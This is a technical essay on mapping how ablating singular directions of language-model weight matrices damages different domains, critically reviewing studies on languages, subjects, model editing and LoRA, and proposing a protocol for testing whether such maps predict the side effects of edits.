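Rank correlation measures how similarly two domains depend on the model's directions. The experimenter ranks all the directions by damage in each domain and correlates the two sets of ranks. A value near 1 means the same directions matter for both domains. If the value for mathematics and French is near 0, for example, the ranking for mathematics does not help predict the ranking for French.

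Two things can distort this number. Strong directions do more damage in every domain, as do their controls, so raw columns can correlate highly even if the model uses quite different directions for each domain. Ranking by normalized damage removes most of that effect. Noise pulls the other way. If r₁ and r₂ are the split-half reliabilities of the two columns, corrected to their full length, then approximately

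observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂)

If two columns have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, a true correlation of 0.9 between them would appear as 0.49. Readers therefore need each column's reliability alongside the correlation, or they may mistake noise for a difference between domains.

As with the split-half test, comparing lists of only the most damaging directions also helps. The Jaccard similarity of two lists is the number of entries they share divided by the number that appear in either. If two top-50 lists share 20 directions, their similarity is 20/80, or 0.25. Two lists of 50 drawn at random from a map of 1,000 directions would have a similarity of about 0.03.

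The length of the lists matters, and they should stop where damage no longer clearly exceeds the controls. Bair and colleagues estimated the importance of heads by removing random sets and fitting a sparse linear model to the scores, which took 100 evaluations instead of 1,024. When they checked this against the ranking from removing heads one at a time, the method had found half of the top two heads on average but only a fifth of the top ten. Removing two heads caused most of the damage, so the order of the rest was largely noise.

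Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, used Jaccard similarity to ask whether models solve mathematics problems with the same weights in English, German, French and Hindi. They scored each weight by its absolute value times the size of the input it multiplies. A weight counted as mathematical if it scored in the top 10% of its layer on translated GSM8K problems but not on general questions in the same language. They also tried other cutoffs. In Llama 3.2 1B, the 10% cutoff gave these overlaps:

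| Languages | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| German and French | 0.322 |
| English and French | 0.204 |
| English and German | 0.194 |
| German and Hindi | 0.177 |
| French and Hindi | 0.173 |
| English and Hindi | 0.151 |
| Chance | 0.047 |

The overlap was generally highest in the middle layers. Shomali and colleagues conclude that the languages share some of the same mechanisms for mathematics, but both the ranking and the baseline need careful interpretation.

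English had the largest set of mathematical weights, which lowers its Jaccard similarity to every other language. If one set has 100 members and another has 50, their similarity can't exceed 0.5, even if the larger set contains the smaller. As they point out, this could explain why Hindi seems closer to German than to English. Taking the same number of directions from each column of a fragility map avoids this problem.

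The chance value assumes that the sets of weights for different languages are independent, but each weight's score depends partly on its absolute value, which is the same in every language. Large weights will tend to appear in several sets for that reason alone. A stronger baseline would compare the German mathematics set with a French set chosen in the same way for another subject.

They also set the selected weights to zero, and performance on mathematics collapsed. With a 5% cutoff in Llama 3.2 1B, removing the English set reduced the GSM8K score by 92% and the MMLU score by 27.5%, from 45.8% to about 33%. The 27.5% figure understates the damage to other subjects because guessing gives 25% on MMLU. The model lost about three-fifths of its accuracy above chance, even though the procedure had excluded the weights that scored highest on MMLU.

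A list of important weights doesn't translate into a list of important singular directions, because removing one direction usually changes nearly every weight in the matrix. But two methods for studying weights also work for directions. One is to compare the lists for different domains. The other is to test directly whether domains share directions, for example by removing the directions that matter for mathematics in German and measuring the damage to mathematics in French.

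### Languages and school subjects

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) report in *Decodable but Not Detachable* that languages separate far more cleanly than school subjects. In instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, they measured the average activation of each MLP neuron (one entry of the MLP's expanded vector) in English, Spanish, Chinese and Python code, then calculated each domain's share of the total. They silenced the 2% of neurons with the highest share for one domain, measured the loss in all four domains, and subtracted the loss from silencing the same number of random neurons.

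The 0.1% of neurons that were most active overall were excluded, because removing them would have hurt performance in every domain. This guards against the confusion that universal heads can cause.

Silencing a domain's own neurons raised the loss on that domain by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats in the three models, from smallest to largest. It changed the loss on the other domains by an average of −0.012, −0.060 and +0.006 nats. The largest single increase was 8.58 nats, on Chinese in Mistral, while the same ablation raised the loss on English by 0.013. Guessing uniformly among Mistral's 32,768 tokens would give a loss of 10.4 nats, so the model can have kept little or none of its ability to predict Chinese.

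Armstrong and colleagues summarize the separation as a ratio of up to 595 to 1. The underlying result is strong, but the size of the ratio depends mostly on how close the average effect on other domains is to zero. If that average in Mistral had been 0.012 instead of 0.006, the ratio would have halved without any meaningful change in the model. In the other two models the average is negative, so the ratio has no natural interpretation. The difference is a safer measure, and is 1.83, 2.25 and 3.36 nats in the three models.

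They repeated the experiment with questions on quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. None of the 939,008 neurons had a share above 60% for any subject, whereas between 0.65% and 1.14% of them did for a language or code. A simple classifier could still identify a question's subject from the activations more than 85% of the time, so the model represents the subject without having neurons that are active mainly for it.

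The damage for subjects is harder to interpret. Silencing a subject's neurons reduced performance by 0.121 to 0.181 "accuracy points" in that subject and by 0.031 to 0.076 in the others. Armstrong and colleagues describe this pattern as flat, but if the figures are fractions, as seems likely, the drops are 12 to 18 percentage points against 3 to 8, which is a modest separation. The language experiment also measured loss on running text, while the subject experiment measured multiple-choice accuracy. The contrast between languages and subjects would be more convincing if Armstrong and colleagues had measured both in nats.

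Low overlap between the sets of neurons is weak evidence that silencing them does separate damage. For every pair of languages the Jaccard similarity is below 0.003, which the paper takes as a sign of near-complete separation. But a neuron's shares must add up to 1, so a neuron that ranks near the top for Spanish can hardly also do so for Chinese. Two random sets, each with 2% of the neurons, would have a higher similarity of about 0.010. The sets for most pairs of subjects are also nearly disjoint, even though the damage from silencing them is much less specific.

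They then tested the same ablations on 150 GSM8K problems. These are the changes in percentage points, compared with silencing random neurons:

| Neurons silenced | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | −17.3 | −24.0 | −16.0 |
| English | +1.3 | −13.3 | −2.0 |
| Chinese | −1.3 | −10.0 | +0.7 |
| Spanish | −4.0 | 0.0 | −3.3 |

Silencing the code neurons hurt mathematics the most in all three models, although the problems are in English. With 150 problems, the standard error of each difference is about 5 points, so the code results are too large to be chance variation in the questions. However, they all use one random set of neurons for comparison, and silencing that set raised Qwen's score by 5.3 points and lowered Llama's by 8.0. The 10-point fall in Llama after silencing Chinese neurons is only about two standard errors. Armstrong and colleagues attribute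 it to Chinese mathematics in Llama's training data, but they only presume that the data included any.

It is also unclear whether these are code neurons. The English column was Wikipedia text, and no column contained mathematics. A neuron that responds to digits, operators and brackets would have been far more active in Python than in the other three domains, so it would have counted as a code neuron. If the comparison had included mathematics, the same neuron might have looked like one for symbols in general. A direction's specificity therefore depends on which domains the map includes.

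Armstrong and colleagues propose that a model develops separate neurons for domains whose training texts use separate tokens, which is true of different languages but not of different school subjects. This is plausible, but nobody varied the training data to test it. Many of the Spanish and Chinese neurons are in the last layers, so part of the damage may be to the models' ability to output tokens in those languages.

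Silencing a neuron is similar to removing a singular direction, because both make a rank-one change to the down matrix. Silencing a neuron deletes one column, which removes only that neuron's input to the matrix, whereas a singular direction's input vector v usually combines thousands of neurons. The Mistral experiment silenced about 9,200 neurons at once, so the result doesn't imply that any single singular direction is specific to Chinese. An experimenter can check for a connection by summing the squares of v's entries at the Chinese neurons. If those neurons make up 2% of the layer, a random direction would have about 2% of its squared length there, so a direction with 30% would be a natural candidate for ablation.

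### Language and reasoning

Removing information about a prompt's language can even improve a model's mathematics. In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt for each of 11 languages, then used a singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the averages differ. These directions are singular vectors of a table of activations, not of a weight matrix. The researchers projected them out of the middle layers and restored the removed part in later layers.

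On grade-school mathematics problems in the 11 languages, the average score rose by about 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points in all ten models the researchers tested. When they projected out more of the language directions, the models increasingly answered in English whatever the language of the question, so the researchers restored the removed part in later layers.

Zhao and colleagues interpret the gain as evidence that reasoning and language are separable inside the model. In their plots, however, the other languages' activations moved toward the English ones after the projection, and most of the models do best in English. Some of the gain may therefore come from making a question in Thai or Swahili look more like one in English, which is not quite the same as removing language.

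In a fragility map, a direction of this kind could have positive damage on ordinary French and negative damage on mathematics written in French. The result would depend heavily on which tokens the experimenter scores. If the ablated model tends to switch to English, every word of a French solution becomes less likely, and the map will show heavy damage on French mathematics even if the arithmetic has improved. Scoring only the numbers after the equals signs largely avoids this problem.

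The clearest design compares four kinds of text: ordinary English, ordinary French, mathematics in English and mathematics in French. Removing a mathematics direction should lower the log-likelihood of the mathematics in both languages but not of the ordinary text, while removing a French direction should lower it for both kinds of French text. If it falls only for mathematics in French, the direction may serve that combination in particular, or the model may be so much weaker at it that any disturbance has a noticeable effect.

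### Learning what to remove

The studies above choose existing parts of a model and measure what happens without them. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, instead train a small change to the weights that removes one capability and leaves the others alone. To each attention and MLP matrix they add a change of rank 2,

ΔW = (α/2) BA

where B has two columns, A has two rows and α is a fixed scale. This is LoRA, a standard method for fine-tuning a model cheaply. Training reduces the margin between the right and wrong answers to the target task. Penalties on the size of the change, and on what it adds to the activations for general text, limit the harm to everything else.

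In Llama 3.2 1B, the learned changes lowered accuracy by 20 to 43 percentage points on five tasks, including translation, common sense and naming who received an object. Perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 11.1 or rose to 11.2. The average score on 24 varied tasks was 0.50 before the changes and between 0.47 and 0.50 after them.

Fu and colleagues compared their learned change with adding noise to components that eight established methods identified as important. On the recipient-naming task, adding noise to the components one method chose lowered accuracy by 38 points, but it also raised perplexity to 104 and almost eliminated the model's other abilities. The comparison favours their method because it is the only one trained to spare other abilities. The test sets are also small, with 20 to 40 questions per task. On translation, the learned change lowered accuracy by 20 points and the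 best alternative lowered it by 18, a difference of less than one question.

They also conclude that capabilities have few dimensions, because changes of rank 4 and 8 generally removed less than changes of rank 2. This doesn't follow, because changes of rank 4 or 8 can reproduce any change of rank 2, so the weaker result must come from the training. One possible cause is their scaling factor, α divided by the rank, which falls as the rank rises.

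To see which capabilities are related, they correlate the learned weights for different tasks, and find that similar tasks cluster together. Their description suggests that they correlate B and A themselves. If so, the correlations depend partly on an arbitrary choice of factors, because different pairs of B and A can have the same product. Correlating the products BA would avoid this.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to singular directions, because it changes the weights by a few rank-one terms. But it learns the terms' input and output vectors instead of taking them from the matrix. We can compare the two by writing the learned change, ΔW, in terms of the matrix's singular vectors. The fraction of direction k that the change removes is −uₖᵀΔWvₖ / σₖ. The other entries, uᵢᵀΔWvⱼ with i ≠ j, map one direction's input vector to another's output vector, and ablating single directions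 cannot reproduce them.

An experimenter could therefore calculate what share of the learned change's squared size lies in the entries with i = j. For a random change to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the share would be about 1 in 4,096. If the share is far larger for a change that removes mathematics, the directions that change weakens most should also have high specificity for mathematics in the map. If the share is no larger, the model may still depend for mathematics on a small part of the matrix that does not align with individual singular directions. A map made by removing those directions one at a time could miss it.

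## Deciding whether a map can guide an edit

A finished map can guide an edit toward directions whose ablation does little damage, and away from directions whose ablation does a lot, only if three assumptions hold. The edit must affect the model roughly as deleting the directions it changes would, the effect of changing several directions must equal the sum of their separate effects, and the probe sets must cover every ability the edit could harm.

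Writing an edit ΔW in terms of the matrix's own singular vectors, as with the changes that Fu and colleagues learned, shows how demanding the first assumption is. The coefficients are

αᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ ΔW vⱼ

Deleting direction k sets αₖₖ to −σₖ and leaves every other coefficient at zero, so a map contains one measurement for each coefficient with i = j. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 4,096 such coefficients and nearly 16.8 million others, which single ablations never test.

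Edits also rarely remove a direction completely. Suppose deleting a direction does 0.060 nats of damage, and an edit weakens it by 5%. If damage grows in proportion to the amount removed, the edit does 0.003 nats of damage, but if damage grows with the square of that amount, it does 0.00015 nats. Strengthening the direction by 5% would slightly improve the model under the first assumption and slightly harm it under the second.

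### Edits that delete or rescale directions

The map is most useful when the edit is itself a deletion, because the experimenter has already measured that edit's effect. LASER, the search that Sreeram and colleagues sped up with gradients, makes edits of this kind. Sharma, Ash and Misra, who introduced it in *The Truth Is in There* (2023), found that some deletions made a model more accurate without further training, though the models they tested were small by current standards.

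Both LASER and the faster search look for the deletion that most helps one task, so its effect on other tasks remains unknown. If the edit also changes anything besides the deleted directions, the deletion may not be what caused an improvement. Shihab and colleagues saw a small gain after deleting the bottom of the spectrum, but only when they also scaled up the remaining directions, so they don't count it as a benefit of the deletion.

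Rescaling directions is a milder change than deleting them. *Spectral Surgery* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rescaled the singular directions of LoRA adapters, the low-rank changes learned in fine-tuning. The researchers trained rank-16 adapters for mathematics, code, instruction following and common sense on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They decomposed each adapter's change to the output and down matrices, and used gradients from 128 examples to decide which singular values to raise or lower. The edit changed only 1,024 numbers in Llama and 1,152 in Qwen, and kept the sum of each matrix's singular values the same.

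One version of the method uses the sign of the gradient, lowering singular values that seem to hurt and raising those that seem to help. Two others ignore the sign and favour directions with large gradients, one gradually and the other with a sharp cutoff. The random control raises and lowers as many singular values as the cutoff version, by the same factors, but picks them at random. This table gives the change from the unedited adapter in percentage points. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test.

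| Model and test | Signed gradient | Gradual | Cutoff | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | −4.3 | +1.1 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | −1.2 | +0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama, IFEval | −8.2 | +0.7 | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | +4.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | +0.1 | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, HumanEval | +2.4 | +1.8 | +1.8 | +0.6 |
| Qwen, IFEval | −41.7 | −3.8 | −5.5 | +0.7 |
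| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Tian and colleagues report that the best edit beat the unedited adapter in seven of the eight cases. That count is inflated because it uses the best of four versions in each row, chosen after testing, and in the Qwen IFEval row the best version is the random edit. Some of the gains are also tiny. HumanEval has 164 problems, so 0.6 points is one problem and 2.4 points is four. The random edit beat the unedited adapter in five of the eight cases, so a small improvement alone is little evidence that the gradients helped. The gain of 4.4 points on CommonsenseQA is much more convincing, since the random edit gained only 0.3.

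The 41.7-point fall is a reason to doubt the third assumption. The signed version is guided by the loss on example answers, while IFEval checks whether a generated response obeys strict constraints on its form. Tian and colleagues attribute the fall to a conflict between the two. When they removed the limit on the sum of the singular values, the score dropped from 17.3% to 1.7%. A fragility map whose columns measure log-likelihood on ordinary text could miss the same kind of harm.

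Editing more of the model also increased the side effects. Applying the signed version to every type of matrix raised Llama's gain on CommonsenseQA from 4.4 to 5.0 points, but increased its loss on GSM8K from 4.3 to 11.9 points. An experimenter who tested only CommonsenseQA, the target task, would have preferred this broader edit and missed the larger loss.

### Keeping edits away from sensitive directions

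The best support for the other half of the rule, protecting the directions that matter most, comes from work on knowledge editing. Knowledge-editing methods change a model's answer to a particular question by making a small change to its MLP matrices. A few edits usually do little harm, but thousands can ruin a model. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* tracks this process in Llama 3 8B over 2,000 edits, made in 20 rounds of 100 with a method called MEMIT. The success rate of the edits and the model's scores on a set of language-understanding tests held up for about ten rounds, then fell quickly and had almost completely collapsed by the last round. Over the same period, the strongest singular vectors slowly rotated until nearly perpendicular to the originals.

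The paper argues that general ability is concentrated in these strong directions. Keeping only the strongest directions, which together make up 5% of the sum of the singular values, preserved about 62.6% of the model's original test performance. But most of those tests have only two possible answers, so guessing could account for a good part of that figure. The equal-sized random changes described earlier, which did the most harm along the strongest directions, are better evidence.

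To protect these directions, the paper proposes a filter called REVIVE. It finds the smallest number k of leading directions whose singular values make up a chosen share of the total. It then writes each edit in terms of the coefficients αᵢⱼ and sets αᵢⱼ to zero whenever i ≤ k or j ≤ k. What remains of the edit neither responds to a protected input vector nor writes along a protected output vector. For any protected direction,

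(W + ΔW) vₖ = σₖuₖ

exactly as before the edit. The filter therefore covers the coefficients with i ≠ j, which a deletion-based map doesn't measure. It also makes the edit smaller. If it protects a tenth of the directions on each side, a randomly oriented edit keeps 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of its squared size, and an edit concentrated in the protected directions keeps much less.

In a test with 10,000 edits, a model edited using MEMIT with the filter still gave the new answer to 83.45% of the edited questions in one dataset, while MEMIT's performance without the filter had deteriorated rapidly. The filter also generally improved other editing methods, although one became somewhat worse at leaving related facts unchanged.

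This is good evidence for protecting strong directions, but only indirect evidence for using a fragility map, because REVIVE chooses what to protect by singular value. A map would improve on REVIVE only where removing a direction does more or less damage than expected from its singular value. For example, the weakest directions of the unembedding have a disproportionate effect on predictions, and some of the weakest directions in BERT's key matrices matter for one test but not another. REVIVE would treat such directions as safe to edit. Protecting the same number of directions by each method, singular value or measured damage, and comparing the results would show whether the extra measurements are worth making.

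The rotation of the strong directions may also be partly a symptom of the collapse. Performance began to fall quickly after round 10, but the overall similarity between the original and edited dominant subspaces dropped sharply only after about round 15. The filter's benefit suggests that protecting those directions matters, but removing part of every edit also limits how much damage can accumulate. Comparing the filter with one that removes an equally large random part of each edit would separate the two effects.

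*CrispEdit* (2026) looks for safe directions using the curvature of the loss, without ablating anything. Curvature suits small edits because it describes how a slight change in any coefficient, including those with i ≠ j, affects the loss. Suppose the loss is almost flat around the current weights but climbs steeply once a direction has lost half its strength. Ablation would mark the direction as dangerous, even though the curvature correctly shows that a 5% change is safe. Ablation would be the better guide for an edit that removes most of the direction.

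### When fine-tuning contradicts the ablations

*Least but not Last* (Quercia, Bangun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the rule directly. It compares the harm from deleting each direction with the harm from fine-tuning there. Two versions of LoRA prompted the question, both of which start training from a slice of a matrix's singular value decomposition. PiSSA starts from the strongest directions to learn quickly. MiLoRA applies the rule to fine-tuning by starting from the weakest directions, on the theory that the model hardly uses them and so will forget less.

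Quercia and colleagues generalized the two methods so that training could start from any run of neighbouring directions. In the main experiment, they took an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned 32 directions at a time on the smaller Caltech101 dataset. They had first zeroed each direction in turn and measured how much worse the classifier became on ImageNet. The weaker the direction, the less harm this did. Someone using these ablations as a map would therefore have chosen to fine-tune the weakest directions.

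The classifier forgot most when fine-tuning started at either end of the spectrum and least when it started in the middle, so the weakest directions were not among the safest to train, even though they were among the safest to delete. Accuracy on the new photographs reached about the same level wherever training began.

This can happen because training can change directions outside the starting slice. LoRA freezes the rest of the matrix, but the two factors it trains can turn toward any direction, including those the frozen part uses. When Quercia and colleagues wrote the fine-tuned matrix in terms of the original singular vectors, they found changes well outside the chosen slice. Starting with a slice from either end changed the first direction more than starting with one from the middle.

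The ablations were more useful after the fact. For each fine-tuned model, Quercia and colleagues added up the changes to the directions, weighting each one by the harm from deleting it:

Σᵢ pᵢ |αᵢᵢ|

where pᵢ is the harm divided by its largest value. This sum was also higher at the two ends than in the middle, though less clearly than the forgetting itself. So the ablations failed to predict where training would be safe, but combined with the change that training actually made, they gave roughly the right pattern. The comparison used single training runs of an image model. Quercia and colleagues also report reduced forgetting from middle directions on language tasks, but a language model's ablations could relate differently to its forgetting.

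Shihab and colleagues went the other way and trained from the directions that were most harmful to delete. Their version of LoRA starts from a matrix's 16 strongest directions, as PiSSA does, but gives the strongest even more weight by raising each singular value to the power 1.5 and rescaling the total. The table shows how many of 1,000 training updates each method needed to reach a score fixed in advance:

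| Method | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | BIG-Bench Hard | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on the strongest | 540 | 610 | 720 | 860 |
| PiSSA | 680 | 700 | 790 | 930 |
| Standard LoRA | 920 | 840 | 960 | Over 1,000 |

On GSM8K, the new method reached the target in about 30% less time than standard LoRA, including the time for the decomposition, but its final scores were indistinguishable from PiSSA's. A rule that avoids every direction whose deletion damages the model would lose this speedup. Shihab and colleagues caution that sensitivity to deletion does not show which directions are best for adaptation, and speed on the new task does not show how much the model forgot.

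### Finding the cause of a behaviour

Before this work on singular directions, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) whether finding the layer where a model recalls a fact helps in choosing the layer to edit. They located facts with causal tracing, which corrupts a prompt and then restores the activations at one layer to see whether the right answer returns. The tracing results were almost useless for predicting which layer would give the most successful edit. An edit at a different layer can still work by changing what reaches the layer that recalls the fact, or what happens to its output later. The study didn't use singular directions and mainly examined whether edits succeed, so a map could still help avoid side effects even if it can't show where an edit would work best.

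A recent experiment gives a similar picture. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave Qwen3.5 27B access to its own weights and let it write edits in code and test them on practice problems, without gradients or training. The paper contains no map of singular directions and no log-likelihood probes for different domains, but several of the edits weaken a direction in what a matrix writes:

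W − α uuᵀW

Here u points from the model's average hidden state on answers that finish to its average on answers that run out of tokens. Since u is not one of the matrix's singular vectors, the edit usually changes several singular directions slightly.

The two kinds of answers differed most in the late layers, so the model tried those first. Most tests of edits at layers 56 and 48 showed lower accuracy. The model then edited layer 8, where the difference was small, by removing 5% of the direction from the attention and MLP output matrices. On 490 new mathematics problems, with eight answers to each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3% (p = 0.038).

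Early layers are not necessarily better places to edit. In another session, subtracting five times the projection on a similar direction at layer 63, the last layer, raised accuracy by 4.0 points. This edit reverses the projection and makes it four times as large, which ablation doesn't test because it only removes the projection. The largest gain, 6.6 points, came from adding 0.5 to a bias in all 48 of the model's linear-attention layers. That bias is not part of any weight matrix, so it would not appear in a fragility map.

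These results show that simple edits can improve a model, but they are weaker evidence about how to choose those edits. Fan and colleagues report no comparison with an equally large edit along a random direction. They also tested the edits only on mathematics, so the gains may have come with losses in other domains.

### When several changes do not add up

The same paper contains a clear example of changes that interact. Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one down matrix with strong noise, and asked the undamaged model to repair it. The model found the damaged matrix and wrote code that capped its unusually large weights. It then applied the same cap to 19 other matrices that were not damaged. Fan and colleagues tested the parts of the repair separately on 200 problems:

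| Matrices capped in the damaged copy | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| The 19 undamaged matrices | 0.5% |
| The damaged matrix | 55.0% |
| All 20 | 33.0% |

The undamaged model solved 58.5%. If the effects of the two parts of the repair had added up, capping all 20 matrices would have given about 55.5%. The 19 extra changes looked harmless when tested on the damaged copy alone, because that copy already solved nothing and its score couldn't fall. Once the real fault was repaired, they lowered the score by 22 points.

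A small version of a change can also be a misleading guide to the full change. Before choosing how strong the damage should be, Fan and colleagues tried three levels of noise on 24 easy problems, with four answers to each. The intact model got 69.8% right. It got 70.8% with noise at 20 times the matrix's normal spread and 66.7% at 60 times, both within chance variation of the intact score. At 200 times, it got nothing right. If the loss at the middle level were real and grew with the square of the noise, accuracy would have fallen by about 34 points at the strongest level, half the actual drop. Log-likelihood might have shown the decline at a lower noise level, but the experiment measured only accuracy.

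The sequential edits followed a similar course, with ten rounds of little visible harm and then a collapse. Redundancy makes this more likely, because two directions that can replace each other both look like good places to edit. A single edit that changes both, or two edits made months apart, could remove an ability that changing either direction alone seemed to leave intact.

### A test protocol

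None of these studies used a complete fragility map to choose an edit, so anyone who wants to use one should first test whether it predicts side effects. The test needs a specific kind of edit, such as teaching the model 200 new facts, and a measure of success that includes rewordings of the facts. It also needs a second set of probe items that were not used to make the map or choose the edit.

The experimenter then makes the same kind of edit in several sets of directions: the set with the lowest damage in the map, the set with the smallest singular values, and several random sets. All should contain the same number of directions from the same matrices. Quercia and colleagues found that starting the training in a set isn't enough to keep it there. The experimenter can confine each update as REVIVE does, by writing it in terms of αᵢⱼ and keeping only the coefficients for which both i and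 j belong to the set.

The predictions should be on record before anyone measures the side effects. Let fₖ = −αₖₖ/σₖ be the fraction of direction k that the edit removes, and let g(k, d) be the direction's first-order score in domain d. If damage is roughly quadratic in the amount removed, the predicted damage is

P(d) = −Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ ΔWᵢⱼ + Σₖ fₖ² [D(k, d) − g(k, d)]

The first term is the gradient estimate for the whole edit, including the coefficients with i ≠ j. The second uses the map to add the curvature along each direction. Suppose deleting a direction does 0.060 nats of damage and its first-order score is 0.020, so curvature accounts for the other 0.040. Removing half the direction should then do 0.5 × 0.020 + 0.25 × 0.040 = 0.020 nats of damage, and strengthening it by half should do −0.010 + 0.010 = 0. The formula leaves out interactions between directions and the curvature of the coefficients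 with i ≠ j. If most of the edit's squared size is in those coefficients, the map adds little to the prediction.

The gradient term can be computed without a map, so it is the first baseline the map should beat. Two others are the total size of the edit and the sum of the squared changes along the singular directions, Σₖ αₖₖ². The experimenter can rank the edits by each predictor and compare each ranking with the damage the edits do in a domain. With 30 edits, a rank correlation below about 0.36 could plausibly be due to chance.

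Comparisons between sets of directions are fair only when the edits succeed equally often, because an edit that barely changes the model has few side effects. The experimenter should therefore make each edit at several strengths and compare the versions that teach the model, say, 90% of the facts.

The unseen probe items need to include at least one domain that isn't in the map, since the edit may do harm that the map didn't measure. There also need to be enough items to support calling the edit safe. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, 1,600 items give a standard error of 0.005. With a measured damage of 0.002 nats, the true damage could then plausibly be as high as about 0.010, so it makes sense to call the edit safe only if a loss of that size is acceptable.

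Generated answers need a separate test. The original and edited models should answer the same problems with the same random seeds, and the experimenter should count the answers that change from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and from readable to unreadable. The same weights and seed can still produce different answers on different runs, so the experimenter should also run the original model twice to see how many changes to expect without any edit. In Fan and colleagues' tests, which used 490 problems and eight answers to each, the 95% intervals were about ±1.5 points, so smaller losses could easily go unnoticed.

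The edit must also be tested on new problems, because testing it on the problems used to choose it will usually exaggerate the gain. The edit at layer 8 gained 7.3 points on the 39 practice problems from the session that produced it, but only 1.1 points on the 490 new ones. Some of the difference may come from the length limit, which was 4,096 tokens in the practice tests and 16,384 in the later one.

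Here is an invented result for edits that all teach 90% of the facts:

| How the directions were chosen | Predicted damage in code (nats) | Measured damage in code (nats) | Generated programs that stop working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest damage in the map | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.4% |
| Smallest singular values | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| Random | 0.011 | 0.014 | 2.1% |

The map's predictions put the edits in roughly the right order, and using it to choose directions works much better than choosing at random. But choosing by singular value works just as well and requires only a decomposition of the matrix, so the map would not be worth making for this kind of edit. It would be worth making if edits chosen with it caused clearly less damage than those chosen at random or by singular value, both on new items and in generated answers.

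If an edit passes, the experimenter should keep the original weights and an exact record of the change. Shihab and colleagues recommend both, as well as testing the model on the tasks it will perform and having a way to restore the original. The old map no longer applies after an edit, so the experimenter should repeat the ablations for the edited matrices and a sample from the other layers before making another.
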